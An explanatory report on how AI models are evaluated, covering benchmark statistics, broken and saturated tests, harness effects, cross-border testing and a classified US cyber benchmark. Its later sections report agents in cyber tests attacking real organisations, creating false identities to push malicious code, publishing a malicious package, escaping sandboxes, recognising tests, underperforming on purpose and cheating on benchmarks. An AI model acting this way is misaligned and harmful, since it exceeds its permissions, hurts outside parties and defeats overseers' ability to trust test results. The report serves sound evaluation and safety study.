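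The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, applied NIST's draft guidance to a test of whether language models steer home buyers towards different neighbourhoods according to race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that people who checked the raw data found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The test also relied on a commercial model as the judge, and would stop working if the provider withdrew that model. Two testers following the same protocol a year apart might therefore be unable to use the same judge. NFHA asked for a documented plan for replacing judge models.

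### Inspect, the British institute's software

Even with a written protocol, each team has to program the test itself, and two programmers can interpret the same sentence differently. AISI released its evaluation software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024, so anyone can download it, run it and read its code.

A test in Inspect has three main parts. The *dataset* contains the questions or tasks, usually with the expected answers. The *solver* determines how the model tackles them, and can range from a single prompt to an agent with a command line. The *scorer* grades the result by matching text, running a program or asking another model to judge. Testers can replace any of these parts without rewriting the others, so they can give the same tasks to a second model or see how much a better solver raises the score. When a model needs to run its own code, Inspect can confine the code to a *sandbox*,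 an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do.

Inspect also keeps a log of each run. The International Network wants evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code, because others can't reproduce a result from an average score alone. The Network recommends established software such as Inspect or Moonshot, a Singaporean equivalent, in part because both include many public benchmarks and handle routine errors.

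Shared software removes accidental differences between testers, but it also spreads mistakes. If a scorer wrongly rejects a correct answer, ten institutes that use it will all report the same wrong score, and their agreement will make it look more trustworthy than it is. A team that wrote its own scorer might notice the error.

### Two kinds of accuracy, AI 800-3

A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right has an accuracy of 70 per cent. That figure can be used to measure how well the model does on this benchmark, or to estimate how well it would do on similar questions that were not included. NIST published a finished report on the difference, AI 800-3, in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalised accuracy*.

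Let pⱼ be the probability that the model answers question j correctly on any one attempt. For a benchmark with n questions,

benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Generalised accuracy is the average of p over all the questions that could have been in the benchmark. The usual estimate of both is the model's average score. They differ in their *standard error*, which measures how far that estimate is likely to be from the true value:

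standard error for generalised accuracy = s / √n

standard error for benchmark accuracy = √(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / (n√m)

Here s is the standard deviation of scores across questions, m is the number of attempts at each question, and vⱼ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) measures how much the model's result on question j varies between attempts. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score.

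Two invented models, each averaging 70 per cent on 100 questions, show why the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy matters. One always gets the same 70 questions right, so every vⱼ is zero and its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70 per cent however often the testers repeat the run. But it might have scored higher or lower on a different set of 100 questions. The standard error for its generalised accuracy is about 4.6 percentage points, which gives an interval of roughly 61 to 79 per cent. Testers can narrow that interval by adding questions, but not by repeating the run.

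The other model has a 70 per cent chance of answering each question correctly. Its standard error is also about 4.6 points after one attempt at each question. After ten attempts at each, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points for both kinds of accuracy, so repeating the test is worth the money for this model.

Evaluators often use the standard error formula s / √n without saying which kind of accuracy they mean. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that the formula is valid for generalised accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In these cases, one model did better on the test, but there is little reason to expect it to do better on other science questions.

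Keller and colleagues also try a more elaborate method, the *generalised linear mixed model*. A simple version starts from the ability-and-difficulty formula that CAISI used to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. The mixed model also treats the questions' difficulties as a random sample from a wider population, often assumed to follow a bell curve, which lets it make estimates about questions outside the benchmark.

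The NIST team applied the method to 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks. The estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the simple averages, but often had narrower intervals. The method also separated variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question, which revealed differences that the overall scores did not show. For example, models averaged about 83 per cent on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", a set of logic problems. But they were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the penguin problems, while their performance varied less between questions on the logic problems.

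The method can also expose weaknesses in a benchmark. GPQA-Diamond's own difficulty ratings bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Either people and models struggle with different things, or the ratings were poor.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Testers can check some of these against the data, but benchmark questions are not a random sample of all similar questions, because experts write the ones they can think of and perhaps leave out kinds that are hard to grade. A confidence interval for generalised accuracy does not account for this. The problem is greater with a cyber range, because a model that attacks one simulated network ten times has still been tested on only one network.

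### How many runs are enough

AISI's cyber range results from spring 2026 show how much chance can matter. Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. A security official might ask whether either version succeeds more than half the time.

The Wilson interval, named after the American statistician Edwin Wilson, suits small numbers of runs. If p is the observed success rate in n runs, the interval runs from the lower to the upper value of

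( p + z²/(2n) ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 3 successes in 10 runs, p = 0.3 and z² = 3.84, and the calculation goes as follows:

- The centre is (0.3 + 0.192) / 1.384 = 0.356.
- The distance to either side is 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096) / 1.384 = 0.248.
- The interval is therefore 0.108 to 0.603, or about 11 to 60 per cent.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | More than half the time? |
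|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% | Unsettled |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% | Unsettled |
| 9 of 30 | 30% | 17% to 48% | No |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50.2% to 69.1% | Yes, narrowly |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% | Yes |

Neither ten-run result settles the question, because both intervals include 50 per cent. The results also don't show convincingly that the newer checkpoint was better on this range. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time.

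To settle whether the true rate is above or below one half, the testers need more than

n = z² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

runs. If the observed rate stays at 30 per cent, that means about 25 runs. At 60 per cent it means about 97, and at 55 per cent about 385. These figures assume that the observed rate turns out as expected. Testers who plan 100 runs of a model that really succeeds 60 per cent of the time have only about an even chance of a clear answer, because half the time they will see fewer than 60 successes or only just enough. For an 80 per cent chance of a clear answer, they need nearly 200 runs.

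Two hundred runs would cost about $34,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run on Zero Energy, although staff would need many hours to read the transcripts. A precise answer is not always necessary. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts were enough to show that it usually solves that range. A government may also want to act on a model that breaks into a network in 30% of its attempts without waiting to learn whether the true rate is 20% or 50%.

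A confidence interval of this kind reflects only random variation between runs of the same test. The misconfigured router on Zero Energy affected every run, so a thousand more runs would have narrowed the interval around a success rate that was still too high.

### Testing together across borders

The international network of testing institutes began in November 2024 and has ten member governments: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have tried out common tests in three joint exercises.

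The first was a pilot in November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, answering from a supplied text without making things up, and skills in several languages.

For the second exercise, in early 2025, Singapore led a larger group that tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. However, human reviewers and the language model acting as judge sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was safe, and a literal translation could lose the point of a prompt. A difference between the French and Korean results, for example, might come from the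 translation or the judge rather than from the model.

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cyberattacks. The institutes tested open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They focused more on problems with the testing methods than on the scores, which was sensible because nobody yet knew which differences between agents were real.

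In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the British technology ministry, DSIT. The new name fits the network's current focus on measurement and avoids the word "safety", which the American government had already removed from its own institute's name.

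The network published its list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the agreement as preliminary and says it reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including AI 800-2. NIST also says CAISI will use the network to advocate for American interests. Because of this American influence over the text, the agreement between ten members does not represent ten independent opinions, though the influence doesn't make the advice wrong.

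After a further meeting in Seoul, the members expanded the list into the guide on automated evaluations, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates to 24 July. The network has not settled some practical questions, such as whether a cheaper evaluation that uses less computing power still counts as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. These questions matter most to the smaller institutes and private assessors the guide is intended for.

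The guide does not cover red-teaming, trials of human uplift, or tests of what a model tends to do without instruction, and it leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents. The network has therefore agreed most about question sets, which are the easiest tests to repeat, and much less about the tests from which governments learn most about serious misuse.

### Whether to fix the methods now

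One argument for common protocols is that companies otherwise choose how to measure themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) argues that, without well-designed evaluations, governments may end up relying on incomplete or selectively reported information. DeepSeek, for example, rated its V4 Pro much closer to the American frontier than CAISI did. With a common protocol, the two could still have disagreed about which tasks mattered, but readers would have known that different test settings did not cause the gap between their ratings.

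Fixed methods also let evaluators track trends, which is partly why AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens in time-horizon tests. A law that depends on test results needs a procedure that developers can follow and regulators can check. This is one reason EU law calls for standardised protocols in evaluations of the most capable models.

NIST is trying a version of this approach in which it holds the test itself. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which began in July 2026, lets developers submit models for testing on hidden data with common measures and scoring. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* lists quantum science, genomics and public safety as the first subjects. As with DualChem, outsiders cannot check the questions. The programme is voluntary, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results from so few datasets, according to PYMNTS's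 *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The case against standardising test methods now is that they are immature and go out of date quickly. Even Zero Energy, which AISI designed as a harder test, went into use with a faulty router. If a regulation written in 2025 had set the token limit for all cyber tests at 2.5 million, a developer could have reported that GPT-6.2 Astra failed Zero Energy and still complied with the law. Developers can produce several new models in the time it takes to change a regulation. A fixed test also gives developers a target, and a model can score better on it without becoming safer.

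NIST itself concluded, in a draft plan for AI measurement, that no single evaluation or metric could meaningfully measure all of today's AI. In August 2026 it released a draft of AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the method as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". The method could suit a hospital and a bank that use AI for different work, but it is less suitable for comparing the danger of two frontier models, because each developer could build an assessment on which its own model did well.

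The two sides disagree less when the parts of a test that go out of date quickly are treated separately from the rest. A hacking challenge may be useless within a year, but a requirement to report the model version, token budget, number of runs and confidence interval would have been useful in 2024 and probably still will be in 2030. Governments could therefore standardise reporting and statistics first and let testing institutes replace the tasks as models improve, while requiring them to run the old and new tasks side by side for a time so that the trend remains visible. NIST's planned "zero draft" on testing takes a similar approach. NIST outlined it in 2025 as a general framework for designing suitable tests, to be used with more specific international standards from ISO and IEC.

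Even with better reporting, evaluators would still need to agree on how to run the difficult tests. On 24 November 2026, NIST asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a first draft of guidance for measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the administration's new term for AI. Until NIST finishes that guidance, two teams can run careful uplift trials on the same model with different volunteers, amounts of training and definitions of success, and nobody will be able to tell whether a gap between their results comes from the model.

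## What a standard test can miss

Two institutes can follow the same protocol, get the same score and both be wrong, because the tasks are too easy or faulty, or because the test harness limits what the model can do. For a government deciding whether a model is a concern, the most serious errors are those that make it look safer than it is.

### When the tasks run out

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, regularly publishes estimates of their time horizons, a measure AISI also uses for cyber tasks. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times skilled people on most of them, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early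 version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. In the same update to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The arithmetic of the curve explains why. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the time horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take 16 hours and a model solves 90 per cent of them. If b is 2, the horizon is 48 hours, but if b is 1, it is 144 hours. Testers estimate b largely from the tasks that a model fails, and this model fails very few.

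METR (2026) found in March that errors in the human timings probably inflate the 50 per cent horizons of models near the limit of the test. One correction would shorten the horizons of the best models by about 30 per cent, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 per cent.

Evaluators usually respond by adding harder tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The warning about 16 hours followed just over three months later. Long tasks are slow to prepare because one human attempt at a 16-hour task takes two working days. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), evaluators are also struggling with the pace of development and the cost of computing.

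A test that has become too easy, or *saturated*, can still establish a model's minimum ability. If a rule applied to models with a time horizon above eight hours, METR's tasks could show that a model had passed that threshold, but they could not show whether it had passed a threshold of 100 hours.

### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro give models real programming tasks from the history of software projects and run tests on the models' code. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro because SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning its problems or answers had ended up in training data. CAISI still used SWE-bench Verified to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro that April.

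OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July. Frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI audited the tasks to see what the scores meant. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

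Some faults make scores too low, and others make them too high. Some tests require the code to be written in a particular way that isn't in the instructions, and some instructions leave out a requirement or point the model towards the wrong behaviour, so even a good programmer can fail these tasks. Other tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes.

If every broken task had rejected correct work, no model could have scored much above 70 per cent. A model that scored 80.3 per cent must therefore have passed many tasks OpenAI considers broken. Weak tests explain some of these passes. Models may also have copied the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, found that some had taken solutions from the projects' commit histories. The company had already dropped the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

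The true share of broken tasks could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI also has an interest in how the public judges benchmarks that compare its models with competitors' models, although in this case it was correcting its own advice. It now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. METR looks for a related problem in individual runs. Software and staff flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and several people review them before METR decides the score.

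### A weak harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its publisher, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

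| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A tester using the Standard harness would have concluded that Astra needed a lot of reasoning to do moderately well. With the other harness, Astra solved nearly everything at every setting, usually at less than half the cost.

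OpenAI had noticed before Astra's release that the harness could affect a model's scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, which rose when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. Press reports then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had made the same mistake.

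ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with its developer's own tools. The higher score matters more for a government assessing danger.

OpenAI had a clear incentive to point out the settings that improved its ARC-AGI-3 scores. Developers have less incentive to volunteer such settings for a test of whether a model can help someone build weapons, since a high score could delay a release. Testers therefore need to look for these settings themselves. METR does this by trying different harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and fixing failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the chosen harness on a separate, larger set.

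### From a score to harm

Ordinary users may be much worse than testers at getting good results from a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be misused. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no technical instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

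The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

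The models had done well on biology benchmarks, so the trial's result is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of uplift. But it is only weak evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also tracked partial progress, and the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests modest help and makes a very large average effect unlikely for these models and users.

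The participants' experience suggests why the benchmarks were misleading. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and can recognise a bad answer, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or when the model is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Two-fifths of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show manual techniques that are hard to describe in writing.

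The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But models have improved since mid-2025, and a determined person could practise for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They recommend recording progress at each step and running larger pilot studies to avoid overestimating again how many people will finish.

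A model's score on one kind of digital work doesn't reliably predict its score on another. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks. A model that can do hours of programming may therefore fail at a short job involving menus and buttons.

### Tests that reach real people

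The biology trial took place in a secure laboratory. Cyber tests also need containment, because an agent with internet access can do real damage while trying to pass. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the tests that led the institute to pause its riskiest cyber work in August 2026.

AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models on two cyber ranges. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project, then created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

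The agents reached the internet without breaking out of the sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools. It had also turned off the developers' cyber filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even with the correct instructions. The behaviour began on 25 July, when nobody was watching the runs live. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped the tests within an hour.

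Two days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber tests. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its models had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access. It had told the models that they had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environments, had left a connection open.

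In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) argues that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked all of these actions. Tests of a model's full ability have to run without those safeguards, so the test environment must prevent the harm instead.

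Six runs in 141,006 is a tiny proportion, but developers now run so many tests that even rare failures affect real companies. Anthropic has promised more continuous monitoring and closer checks on its suppliers. In an initial search of its own evaluations, METR (2026) had found no evidence by the end of August that agents had hacked outsiders.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use will get a misleadingly good score, however carefully testers repeat the procedure. The problem is most serious for tests of what a model tends to do, but it can also affect tests of ability if a model holds back.

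A follow-up to AISI's July incident shows how difficult it is to interpret good behaviour. Anthropic restarted the GitHub run from a particular point and let four models continue. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for the other three, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Either could produce the same low score, but only improved training would offer much reassurance about how the models behave outside a test.

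Models can also mistake reality for a test. Before publishing its package on PyPI, Mythos 5 reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that the network was simulated, partly because the date on the computers was 2026. AISI later told the model repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. Kumari reports that the model often acknowledged the possible harm and continued anyway, so mistaken belief cannot fully explain its behavior.

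Testers can study these beliefs by reading a model's written reasoning, although it may not reveal everything that affects the model's choices. They can also change what the model knows about its situation and see whether it behaves differently, as AISI did. Some evaluators report awareness as a separate result. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists awareness, sabotage and deliberate underperformance among the subjects of the organisation's May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark.

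Using several different tests also helps. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In AISI's simulated supply-chain test, however, Astra attacked far more often than Sol. The tasks were different, and evaluation awareness need not explain the reversal. Still, anyone who saw only OpenAI's result would have been far too confident in Astra's restraint.

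### The case against relying on tests before release

Testing a product before it goes on sale makes sense when the main danger is to customers, as with cars or toys. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that AI is different because a model can endanger the public while still inside the company. Someone could steal it, or an employee could misuse it. AI agents the company uses internally could sabotage research or copy themselves to outside computers. Some of these problems could arise during training. A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent them.

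METR wants developers to predict a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely. It also calls for stronger protection against theft, closer monitoring of internal use, and more openness about unreleased models. Theft is a particular concern because a model's files remain worth stealing even if the company withdraws the model from customers.

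When METR published this argument in January 2025, it was largely a warning about what might happen. A year later, METR began a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that the agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face then happened during safety testing, before the public had access to the models.

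Defenders of these tests reply that governments would know much less without them. CAISI, for example, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. AISI similarly says of its July incident that the institute exists to discover such behaviour in "a controlled evaluation". That phrase overstates the control, since a volunteer's caution stopped the malicious code. But AISI did discover the behaviour and publish it, whereas outsiders might never have heard of it if it had happened inside a company. METR itself accepts that testing before release is probably necessary, but objects to treating it as sufficient.

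Outside reviewers have begun to look further inside companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's reasoning using only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Under a later arrangement, six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* explains that Anthropic cannot block their findings but can remove some kinds of confidential information. Such *embedded evaluators* could investigate training and internal use, which a test of the finished model can't cover. The companies still choose the evaluators and set the terms, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points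 out. Anthropic's first choice, Accenture, was already its business partner.

Governments could partly address METR's objection by running their existing tests earlier, for example when a developer first gives a model to its own staff. The developer would have to agree to hand the model over by then.

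## The classified US benchmark for cyber capability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the US government a second way to test unreleased models, alongside CAISI's agreements with developers. The order covers only cyber capability. Both the tests and the level of ability that brings a model under the order are classified, so outsiders can't check them.

The signed order is milder than its drafts. An early draft would have made the reviews compulsory, and another called for 90 days' access instead of 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

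### What the order says

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the work to the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of War acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), its electronic intelligence agency, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The departments had 60 days and had to consult NIST, among others. Section 3, which covers the tests, doesn't mention CAISI.

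Section 3(a) orders a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has crossed it, or both.

A threshold based on capability tracks danger more closely than one based on training compute, but a developer can't be sure whether a model crosses it until someone has run the tests.

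Section 3(b) orders a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will use it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company planned to release a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January.

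The early access is also meant to help defenders. The order directs CISA to make it easier for public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under section 3, but not what they can do under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer that objected to a designation, or to a review that lasted 40 days, would need another legal ground for a claim.

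### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 the White House said the framework had been ready by its deadline but did not say what it contained. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

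Officials presented the framework to selected companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026) reported that they didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials also told the companies about plans for a public event to promote the framework.

The White House had not published the framework when CBS News reported on it on 10 September, and does not appear to have done so by early December. Public knowledge of its contents comes mainly from unnamed people who attended the August meetings or heard about them.

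### How a developer would go through it

Suppose that Larkfield, the fictitious developer of Heron, is an American company with a new model that is good at breaking into networks.

1. Larkfield asks the government whether the model is covered. It may not know whom to ask, because in September companies were still unsure how to approach the government and who would review their models.
2. Officials run the classified benchmark, and the NSA director decides. The order lets them share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which doesn't guarantee that Larkfield will see its score. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, warns that developers without security clearance may not learn the result.
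3. If the model is covered, Larkfield can hand it over for up to 30 days. Officials reportedly want a version as close as possible to the one Larkfield will release. They would keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.
4. Larkfield and the government choose the trusted partners. There are no published criteria for choosing them.
5. Larkfield releases the model. The order doesn't say what should happen if the results are alarming, and it gives officials no new power to stop the release.

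| Part of the process | What is public |
|---|---|
| Executive order | The full text |
| Benchmark tasks and scoring | Nothing, because they are classified |
| Threshold | Nothing, though officials may tell some developers |
| August framework | Press accounts of parts of it |
| Names of covered models | The order doesn't require the government to publish them |
| Test results | The order doesn't require the government to publish them |
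| Trusted partners | No criteria or official list |

Thirty days is long enough for a serious cyber test, since AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy 12 times in four days. But asking for a nearly finished model is open to METR's objection to late tests, because the developer's own staff may already have used the model for months.

One reported rule might help with that. An August report, also titled Axios' *Scoop* (2026), says "employees" would have limited access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, a company that volunteers would have to restrict internal use of its best model for up to a month, while a competitor that didn't volunteer could keep using its own.

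The framework also seems to define a covered model differently from the order. According to Axios, the model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The order mentions only cyber capability and makes no exception for open models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

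Leaving them out creates a gap. AISI estimated that Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that lag persists, the government could spend a month reviewing a closed American model, and within the year anyone could download an unreviewed model with similar abilities. But a voluntary scheme would do little about this even if it covered open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. CAISI can already test such models after their release, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

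### What the Super Intelligence Force changes

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Department of War and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

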